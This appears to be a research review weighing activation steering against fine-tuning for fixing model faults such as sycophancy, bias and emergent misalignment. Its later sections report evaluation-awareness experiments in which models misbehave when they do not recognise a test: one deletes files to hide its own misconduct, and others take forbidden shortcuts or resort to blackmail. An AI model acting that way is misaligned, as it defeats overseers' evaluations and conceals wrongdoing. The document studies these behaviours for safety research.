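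The result most relevant to deployed models comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five types of truth. Each probe worked well on the other four types and on some existing honesty tests, but the probes failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes transferred better to sycophancy in base models, which haven't had the further training that produces a chat model. That training apparently makes the model represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of untruth.

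A probe trained on all the types together did well on every dataset, so a shared direction exists, but a developer is unlikely to find it from factual questions alone. ITI's gains on other question sets, reported earlier, don't show whether it would reduce sycophancy, because all those sets tested knowledge.

### From one model to another

A developer who adopts a published method usually has to rebuild it for a different model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers each tested only a few models.

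The first method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the token probabilities implied by the last layer with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. DoLa is closely related to the interventions in this report, but it reads activations without changing them. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, using the best settings they found for each model. Accuracy rose on two models, stayed the same on five and fell on three. The largest gain, from 26% to 32%, was on the first-generation Llama 7B, from the only model family that DoLa's developers had tested. The largest loss, from 44% to 39%, was on Qwen 2 72B.

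DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. But Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers often jumped at the same layer. When that happens, a comparison with earlier layers gives little information.

The other two methods change activations directly and are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as "hot → cold, tall → short" for antonyms. To make a function vector, the researchers average the output of each selected attention head over prompts with such examples, then sum the averages. They add this vector to the residual stream for a prompt without examples. A task vector is the residual stream from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the residual stream at one layer. The researchers used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation.

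The table compares each model's accuracy with a vector to its accuracy with five worked examples. It shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

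Function vectors failed to recover half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings separately for each combination and reported the highest score.

Function vectors also rest on the idea that a few heads carry out a task, which held in some cases but not in others. When Mistral 7B had to name capital cities, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design features, but found no pattern that explained which models responded.

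Tan and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B were mostly easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B as well, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers concluded that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. But they compared only two models, and the correlation could be high even if steering were much weaker in one of them, because it concerns the ranking of behaviours. The result may help a developer guess which behaviours to try first on a new model, but not how large the effect will be.

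### How later computation can undo an intervention

An intervention at one point in a model can lose part of its effect because later components respond to it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers ablated one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, and another attention layer often made up for part of the loss. They also found that MLPs in late layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

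*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied single attention heads, using a million tokens of text and the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. It compared what each head contributes directly to the score of the correct next token with how far the score falls when the head's output is swapped for its output on a different text. Any shortfall is self-repair:

**self-repair = direct contribution removed − actual fall in the score**

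If a head contributes 2 points to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired 1.5 points of the loss. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in Pythia's last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. The likely cause there is the final normalisation, which rescales what remains once the head's contribution is removed.

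Self-repair matters most for interventions that suppress a component. A developer who switches off a head linked to false answers may get a smaller change than the head's own contribution suggests, so a small change doesn't prove that the head was unimportant. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, discussed earlier, found that switching off such heads usually corrected the answers, so repair does not always cancel the benefit. Both self-repair papers studied removal, so they are only indirect evidence about methods such as ITI, which add a vector.

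### Recovery within a long answer

A model can also visibly recover from an intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered five models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 requests for explanations. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers amplified a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second attempt explained probability but also brought in a law from optics.

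The researchers set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the text openly restarted, and scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of them. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart.

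Self-correction doesn't require the model to detect the intervention. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. Reading the off-topic text was evidently enough to cause a restart. When the unsteered model restarted, it improved about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

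The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers compared three kinds of text written under continued steering, using a separate 100-point scale for relevance. Answers with no helpful opening scored 8.7, answers that continued from an on-topic opening written without steering scored 30.4, and text that followed real restarts scored 54.5. On-topic text just before a passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

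Some internal features seem to be involved in self-correction. When McKenzie and colleagues set 26 features associated with it to zero, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features of similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it was drifting off topic had a much larger effect, raising the share of answers with a restart to 31.7% and the share with a successful recovery to 14.8%.

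McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behaviour could undermine safety interventions such as ITI. They did not test this, because they steered only towards irrelevant topics. A safety intervention usually produces text that still answers the question, so the model would be less likely to restart. The risk seems greater if the steered text conflicts with the prompt, for example when a malicious system prompt tells the model to be dishonest and the intervention makes the answer honest.

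The 3.8% could also understate recovery, since the researchers counted only open restarts and not answers that drifted back to the subject without comment.

### What open models can show about the strongest ones

Some evidence suggests that steering gets weaker as models grow. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three sizes of Llama 2 towards and away from refusal. They summarised the largest effect y at any layer, for a model with x billion parameters, as

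**y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)**

This gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The curve is not a reliable law, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually fit any three points. The study also tested only one behaviour in one family of models, and a stronger shift might have restored the effect.

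*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering for truthfulness scaled poorly beyond 7 billion parameters because larger models more often answered "I have no comment". Adding worked examples to the prompt largely solved this, and steering then improved truthfulness at every size up to 65 billion.

Other results suggest the opposite. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters. In the Qwen tests described in the previous section, steering changed jailbreak resistance more in larger models. Capping and honesty steering have both had substantial effects on Llama 3.3 70B. Size alone therefore doesn't predict whether an intervention will work on a much stronger model.

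How a model was trained may matter more than its size. Most of the models in this section are ordinary chat models, while many of the strongest current models reason at length before they answer. McKenzie and colleagues note that open self-correction is well documented in models trained to reason. Such models might recover from steering more often than Llama 3.3 70B did, and a long chain of reasoning would give them more chances to do so. None of these studies tested whether they do.

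In a model of any size, an intervention can have a positive average effect and still push some questions the wrong way, so a positive average is no better as evidence of reliability on a stronger model. The exact figures, such as the third of questions pushed the wrong way, may differ in other models. A company can repeat the question-by-question test on its own model, but outside researchers would need access to the activations.

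## Does training the model work better than intervening on it?

On the few faults where researchers have tried both, training usually does better. But much of its advantage comes from using training to choose the shift in the model's activations, which a developer can do without changing the model's original weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning.

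In the 2023 test, ITI beat supervised fine-tuning, but later work with other training methods got a different result.

### Training the shift itself

ITI calculates a fixed vector for each selected attention head from average activations. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, also add a fixed vector to selected heads, but they learn it:

1. Attach an adjustable multiplier to every number in every head's output. Train the multipliers on the task while the original weights stay frozen, with a penalty that keeps most of them near 1.
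2. Keep the heads whose multipliers changed most, and discard the multipliers.
3. Add a vector v to each kept head's output, so that h becomes **h + v**, and train only these vectors.

LoFiT's vectors are the same at every token, so a developer can store them in the model as biases, as with ITI. LoFiT therefore counts equally well as fine-tuning or an intervention.

Yin and colleagues tested it on three tasks with 134 to 326 training questions each. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, along with MQuAKE, which states an invented fact and asks a question that depends on it, and CLUTRR, which asks how two characters in a short story are related. The table shows accuracy on Llama 2 7B. The methods that act on heads shift 32 of the model's 1,024 heads, while RepE, an untrained method, shifts a whole layer.

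| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.4% | 18.9% | 64.7% |
| ITI | 33.4% | 34.5% | 68.2% |
| RepE | 46.8% | 37.9% | 66.2% |
| Trained vectors, random heads | 46.6% | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Trained vectors, ITI's heads | 57.1% | 73.8% | 86.7% |
| LoFiT | 58.1% | 73.4% | 89.7% |
| LoRA | 52.6% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

Training the vectors accounted for most of LoFiT's improvement over ITI. On TruthfulQA, replacing ITI's calculated vectors with trained ones at the same heads raised accuracy by 24 points, and switching to LoFiT's heads added only 1 more. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's finding that well-chosen shifts work at many heads. LoRA, which changes the weights, did no better overall than LoFiT. It trained about 4.2 million parameters, while a version of LoFiT that shifted 96 heads trained about 12,000 and scored much the same.

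The multiple-choice test favours the trained methods. For TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues trained on pairs of true and false answers to raise the probability of the true one relative to the false one, which is almost exactly what the test measures. When GPT-4 judged written answers instead, the trained methods' lead over ITI was smaller but still large. The true-and-informative score was 33.1% for the unmodified model, 42.6% with ITI, 56.6% with LoRA and 58.9% with LoFiT.

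The researchers also tuned the methods unequally. They searched for the best learning rate and penalty for LoFiT on each model and task, and the best learning rate for LoRA. For ITI, they fixed the number of heads in advance and varied only the strength, settling on 15 everywhere. ITI was designed for truthfulness, so its weak results on invented facts and family relationships are not very surprising.

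Some of the trained models' gain may come from the benchmark's tendency to reward denials, which an earlier section described. For example, when asked for the largest living animal species that eats only plants, Llama 2 13B trained with LoRA replied that there are no such species.

ITI also had worse side effects than LoRA or LoFiT. After fitting each method to TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU. Average accuracy was 60.0% for the unmodified model, 56.9% with ITI, 58.8% with LoRA and 60.5% with LoFiT. ITI had improved all three scores on LLaMA-7B in 2023, but that benefit did not carry over to this model.

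### How far can an activation change imitate a weight change?

Suppose part of a layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix of weights W. A developer can change either one:

W(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

Training and intervention both add something to the original output Wh. Training adds ΔWh, which varies with the input, while a constant steering vector adds the same amount every time. An intervention can remove much of this difference if Δh, the change it makes to h, also depends on h.

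In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained shifts of this kind and applied them to the residual stream after each layer. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. A-PSR, another trained activation method, also compared well with LoRA in the SteerScope tests by Yang and colleagues.

The two kinds of change are still not interchangeable. A simplified layer shows why. It outputs x + F(x), where x is the incoming value and F(x) is the layer's own contribution, equal to x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 then give 4 and −2. Suppose the developer wants 4 and −1:

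- Reweighting F(x) can't change the second output, because F(−2) is 0.
- Halving the finished output turns −2 into −1, but also turns 4 into 2.
- Tripling F(x) and then halving the total gives 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 4 and 0.5 × (−2 + 0) = −1.

Fine-tuning this layer corresponds to the first change and steering after it to the second. A real model's many layers loosen both restrictions, but Adila and colleagues found that training weights and activation shifts together beat training either alone by up to 3.8%. They had to add a constraint to stop the two from learning the same thing.

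### Sycophancy: ablating heads or training them

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a narrow form of sycophancy. A model answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model gives a final answer. When Llama 2 13B had answered correctly, it almost always admitted a mistake it hadn't made, and kept its correct answer only 19% of the time.

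To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output from when the user agreed with the answer. They measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to begin with an apology. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

They then tried two remedies on these heads. The first was ablation, which sets a head's output to an average. As they ablated more heads, the share of needless apologies fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 44%. The second, pinpoint tuning, trains the weights of the top 64 heads and freezes everything else. The training conversations taught the model to defend correct answers and to correct wrong ones.

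| Llama 2 13B | Doesn't apologise for a correct answer | Keeps a correct answer | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% | 18.9% | 49.0% | 30.3% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6% | 84.1% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 25.3% |
| LoRA | 70.0% | 79.7% | – | – | 37.9% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 71.9% | 86.7% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 35.5% |

Ablation stopped more of the apologies than pinpoint tuning did, but the trained model's accuracy after the challenge was about 4 points higher. Chen and colleagues give mathematics and reasoning scores only for the trained models, so the comparison leaves out ablation's side effects. They also didn't test a steering vector, which might have done better than ablation.

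Full fine-tuning helped surprisingly little, raising accuracy after the challenge by less than 2 points. The model kept most of its correct answers when challenged, but it had fewer before the challenge. On Mistral 7B, full fine-tuning cut the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, from 65.8% to 8.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

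The full fine-tuning baseline may be weaker than it needed to be. Full fine-tuning ran for 120 steps and pinpoint tuning for 240, although Chen and colleagues say they stopped when the training error levelled off. They used a peak learning rate one tenth as high for full fine-tuning on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the mathematics score fell by less than 1 point. They suggest that these models' original training makes them more robust, but gentler fine-tuning could also explain the difference. LoRA avoided the damage on Llama without any search for the right heads.

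Choosing the heads did help somewhat. Training 64 random heads preserved 74% of correct answers on average, compared with 87% for the selected ones.

Neither full fine-tuning nor pinpoint tuning made Llama 2 13B much less sycophantic in general. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research where the user had stated an opinion, the model agreed with the user 83.5% of the time before training, 80.7% after full fine-tuning and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. The trained models had mostly learned to withstand one kind of challenge, so training, like steering, can fail under a distribution shift.

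### Adding and subtracting weights

*Editing models with task arithmetic* (ICLR 2023) introduced the task vector, a weight-based counterpart to the steering vector. It is calculated by subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights. (The activation-based task vectors in the previous section share only the name.) Adding a task vector to a model's weights strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it has roughly the opposite effect.

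In 2025 Fierro and Roger used this idea to compare weight changes with activation changes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, and subtracted one set of weight changes from the other:

**new weights = original weights + k × (changes towards the behaviour − changes away from it)**

The multiplier k works like the strength of an intervention. In tests on sycophancy and misaligned behaviour, the weight changes often carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of input than activation steering did, before general ability suffered. A plausible reason, given above, is that a weight change produces a different shift for each input. However, changing the weights requires two fine-tuning runs for every behaviour, while a steering vector needs only recorded activations.

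Researchers can also combine weight changes. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 13B against sycophancy and another on mathematics, then averaged the two sets of weight changes. The merged model kept 87.7% of its correct answers when challenged. It scored 40.4% in mathematics, retaining about two thirds of the gain from mathematics training alone.

A layer that is good for steering may not be the best one to train. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gave a model an unsafe persona in one subject area and measured how far it spread to others. Fine-tuning deeper layers generally led to less spread. Steering showed no consistent trend with depth, although it produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer.

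### Emergent misalignment: suppressing a feature or retraining

Honesty steering, described earlier, left about half of the wider misalignment in a Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Steering with a direction taken from the misalignment itself works better.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity seemed to have risen most on 44 test prompts, then steered the model with each one.

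The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They used the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

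Retraining was simpler. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, in 30 small steps, reduced its misalignment to essentially zero. Training it on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

On the insecure-code model, retraining did at least as well as suppression, and it needed no allowance for incoherent answers. But this was the model on which suppression worked best. The retraining test doesn't show whether 120 good examples would have fixed the legal-advice model, where suppression fell short. Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

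Retraining didn't remove all the misbehaviour either. On a broader set of tests, some kinds had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject apparently reduced the wider misconduct more than the fault that had started it.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* narrowed the gap between intervening and retraining. It examined features whose activity had fallen during the bad training and strengthened them again. The best of 1,000 candidates is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Adding this feature at every token brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of the misaligned models, which is about as good as retraining. The post doesn't report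 how this affected exam scores or other behaviours.

The approach also seems to work outside OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and returned misaligned ones to nearly their original rates of misalignment by steering single features.

### Training safety into more heads

Training, unlike a fixed shift, can also change how a model produces a behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the chat models they tested depended heavily on a small share of their attention heads to refuse harmful requests. They proposed training that distributes refusal across more heads.

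Their method switches heads off at random while the model practises refusing. If p is the chance of switching off a head, its output during training becomes

**0 with probability p, or output / (1 − p) otherwise**

With p set to 0.5, each training step turns off about half the heads in each layer and doubles the output of the rest, which keeps the average output the same. The model can't rely on any particular head, so more of them have to learn to support a refusal. After training, every head works normally.

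The training data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and a larger number of harmless ones, each paired with the model's original answer. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, Huang and colleagues left all heads on for the harmless examples and gave those examples 80% of the weight in training. The table shows the share of harmful answers under four automated jailbreak attacks, before and after training.

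| | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

General ability changed little. The largest fall on any of seven benchmarks was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on a science exam. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 2 points on Llama 2, from an already very high 79%, and fell slightly on the other three models. O'Brien and colleagues caused far more overrefusal when they amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, though the models and tests differ.

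The table compares the trained models with the originals, which had not received the extra refusal practice, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from switching off heads and how much from practising refusals. After training, though, ablating the most important heads increased harmful answers much more slowly than before, which is separate evidence that safety did spread across more heads.

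### What each approach costs

In these studies, steering has only a small data advantage over training, despite its reputation for needing less. LoFiT learned from as few as 134 questions, and OpenAI's retraining used 120 examples. With 100 or fewer training examples, LoFiT did better than LoRA on the two reasoning tasks. Pinpoint tuning used more data, about 7,700 conversations in batches of 32.

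Training also took little computing, at least for small models. Yin and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. On Llama 2 13B, Chen and colleagues processed 9.7 examples per second with pinpoint tuning and 2.8 with full fine-tuning. At those speeds, their training runs would have taken about 13 and 23 minutes, not counting the search for heads or for good settings. Full fine-tuning takes far more computing for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

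An intervention can take a lot of work to prepare. OpenAI's feature suppression relied on a sparse autoencoder with millions of features and a search through 1,000 candidates. Researchers can reuse the autoencoder for other faults, but collecting 120 good training examples would have been a much easier way to fix this one alone.

Training on harmless data can have unexpected side effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary human-written datasets. A retrained model therefore needs the same checks as a steered one for lost ability, changed behaviours and weakened safeguards. Those checks could easily take longer than such short training runs, in which case an intervention would not reach users much sooner than a retrained model.

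Steering's clearest advantage is still that an operator can adjust it for each request. Ostermann and colleagues rate full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. Even a developer who has kept the old weights can't apply the change to only some requests without running two versions of the model or using a removable module such as LoRA.

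## Does an intervention hide a fault that training should fix?

The main objection to leaving an intervention switched on is that it covers a fault the developer should remove by training. The objection combines three claims:

- The fault stays in the weights and returns when the patch is off or out of its range.
- The patch removes the symptom by which people would have noticed the fault.
- A working patch weakens the developer's incentive to retrain.

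The claim about the weights is true almost by definition, but training often has a similar weakness. Experiments support the claim about symptoms, at least on tests of social bias. The claim about incentives is still supported only by argument.

### What stays in the weights

An inference-time intervention does not change the model's weights, so the faulty behavior returns as soon as someone switches the intervention off. It also returns whenever a gate fails to activate the intervention, or when a prompt differs too much from the ones the developer used to build it.

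Storing ITI's shift in the weights doesn't repair the fault. As an earlier section showed, a developer can add the shift to the model as a bias, but the edited model gives the same answers as a model that has the shift applied at inference, including on the questions where ITI fails. Someone who knows the shift can subtract it and recover the original model, because the computation that produced the false answers is still there. Whether the fault is repaired depends on how the model behaves across many inputs, not on where the change is stored.

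Training can also suppress a behaviour without removing its basis. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky used steering to bring out gender bias in a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. In a more worrying case, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training, as cited by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A patch leaves the fault in the weights, but retraining may not remove it either.

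### A better score with the same bias

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (ICML 2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social bias and looked at which outputs became rarer. In pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, a difference that was not visible in aggregate scores.

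For example, suppose a model completes 100 sentences, and its score is the number of completions that are both relevant and free of stereotypes.

| | Stereotyped | Relevant, not stereotyped | Unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Steering that reduces bias | 32 | 48 | 20 | 48 |
| Steering that suppresses unrelated outputs | 50 | 48 | 2 | 48 |

Both interventions raise the score by 18 points, but the second doesn't remove any stereotyped completions. A different score might not reveal this. For example, the share of stereotypes among relevant completions also falls in the last row, from 62.5% to 51%. If the 18 formerly unrelated completions had split in the original 5 to 3 ratio of stereotyped to other relevant completions, the score would still have risen to about 37, while the number of stereotyped completions would have risen to about 61.

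Producing fewer unrelated outputs may be good in itself, but a developer would mistakenly record the improvement as less bias. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations along fewer directions, so that a shift aimed at one behaviour also affects others.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found a related problem with BBQ, the stereotype test that Anthropic used in its study of 29 features. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't give enough information to choose between two people. The usual score for these questions is

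**ambiguous bias score = share of questions answered × preference for the stereotype among those answers**

A model can therefore lower its score just by declining to choose. If it answers 80% of the questions with a preference of 0.20, its score is 0.16. If steering makes it answer only 40%, the score improves to 0.10 even though the preference rises to 0.25.

With one ordinary steering set-up, the score on ambiguous questions improved in all 11 categories of BBQ, by 0.143 on average. The preference among answered questions fell in only 8 categories, by 0.020 on average. It rose for age and religion and hardly changed for disability. The share of questions answered fell in every category. Declining is often the right response to an ambiguous question, so answering fewer isn't necessarily harmful, but it gives little evidence that the preference has gone.

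The study also compared six kinds of intervention on the age questions. Their effects on stereotyping ranged from a drop of 0.113, with a prompt alone, to a rise of 0.034. Every kind that changed the preference also made the model answer less often. A random direction produced no change, measured to three decimal places, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain these effects.

Internal measurements can also mislead. *Fair on the Surface* (2026) steered two Qwen models that recommend items to users. Steering cut a measure of gender bias in the activations by a factor of three to eight, but in some cases bias in the recommendations rose. The paper calls steering the correct tool for the internal problem in those cases, and warns that an auditor who saw only the outputs would call it a failure. But it is a failure for the people who receive the recommendations, because reducing bias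 in the activations helps them only if it makes the recommendations fairer.

These results support the claim that a patch can remove a symptom and leave the fault. They don't show that patches do this more often than training does, since fine-tuning could also improve a model's score without fixing the fault.

### Suppressing "this is a test"

An intervention can also expose a fault. Models increasingly recognise when a conversation is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its results overstate how well it will behave with real users. Researchers can check for this by finding directions in the model's activations associated with tests, steering against them, and seeing whether the model behaves worse.

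Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment in detail:

1. Collect 14 directions. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four were differences between activations on paired prompts, for example one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one.
2. Steer against one direction at every token, choosing a strength that has a visible effect without garbling the text.
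3. Compare the model's conduct with its unsteered conduct and with its conduct under ten random features of the same length.

The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations that offer the model a chance to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Steering against any of the 14 directions reduced these remarks. Some directions also made the model misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of cases, though the rate was 5% or less for most directions. The random features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehavior.

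In one honeypot, the model learned from company emails that a compliance scan might uncover its own misconduct and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When Anthropic steered against the difference between "testing" and "conversation" prompts, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the unsteered model may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

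Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. Each automated audit in the table is a set of conversations in which another model creates situations to draw out misconduct.

| Model and test | Change when steering against test awareness | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | Misconduct from 0% to at most 8–9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, research sabotage | From 0% to a few percent | – |
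| Sonnet 4.5, financial crimes | Stayed at 0% | – |
| Opus 4.5, automated audits | Modest rise in misconduct | Similar but weaker rise |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Slight rise with some directions | No rise |
| Opus 4.5, deception and sycophancy | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes as large |
| Mythos Preview, automated audits | Moderate rise, mostly in helping with misuse | Smaller or not significant |

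In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic judged that test awareness influenced the model noticeably less than it did Sonnet 4.5, though the steering directions and tests differed. Researchers also steered Opus 4.5 against both test awareness and refusal to check whether it was hiding ability on biology questions. Its scores did not change significantly.

In 2026, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview along directions for recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. Steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

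There is less information about the newest models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) criticises the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving almost no estimate of how awareness changes that model's conduct. Anthropic had reported internal readings that linked test awareness to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The readings come from an investigator using interpretability tools and a judge model. They can suggest that awareness mattered, but they don't measure what the model would have done without it.

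A simpler experiment suggests that the effect could be large in this generation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 53% and 57%. The author calls the findings very tentative, and this one covers a single environment. The experiment also only increased the model's awareness of being tested and did not try to reduce it. If the model already half suspected a test without the added line, its rate of cheating in real use could be higher than 34%.

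### Why the steering results are hard to read

Steering can make a model misbehave simply by damaging it. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without any of the reasoning it usually writes before misbehaving, and that the intervention might have impaired its judgement. The control directions are there to measure such damage, and they suggest a rough correction:

**effect of awareness ≈ rise when steering against awareness − rise with control directions**

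Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations without steering, 12% with control directions and 16% with awareness suppressed. The estimated effect of suppressing awareness is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that both kinds of direction do the same damage, but directions of equal length may not. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built the controls from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These are probably fairer controls than random features because they come from the same kind of procedure as the awareness directions.

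A direction may also represent more than test awareness. Anthropic considered that its directions might mix recognition of tests with ethical conduct, so that steering against them would weaken both. It thought this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mentioned good or bad behaviour, but couldn't rule it out. Even if the model behaves well because it recognises a test, it need not be scheming to pass, because recognising the test could remind it of its principles.

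These problems would make the effect of awareness look too large, but the experiment could also underestimate it. A model that remarks on tests less often may still recognize them. If steering removes only half of that recognition, the experiment measures only part of its influence. Anthropic could not simply steer more strongly, because it had already chosen strengths near the highest that kept the text normal.

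Hua and colleagues took a different approach in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, Hua's team trained a model to write type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) during tests but not in ordinary use. The model treated any work for a fictional testing company as a test. Steering it towards ordinary use reduced the type hints. Because the researchers had trained both behaviours into the model, they knew which one a successful intervention should bring out. Nobody knows this about Claude's conduct in a real crisis. A deliberately trained habit may also be easier to switch off than one that developed unintentionally.

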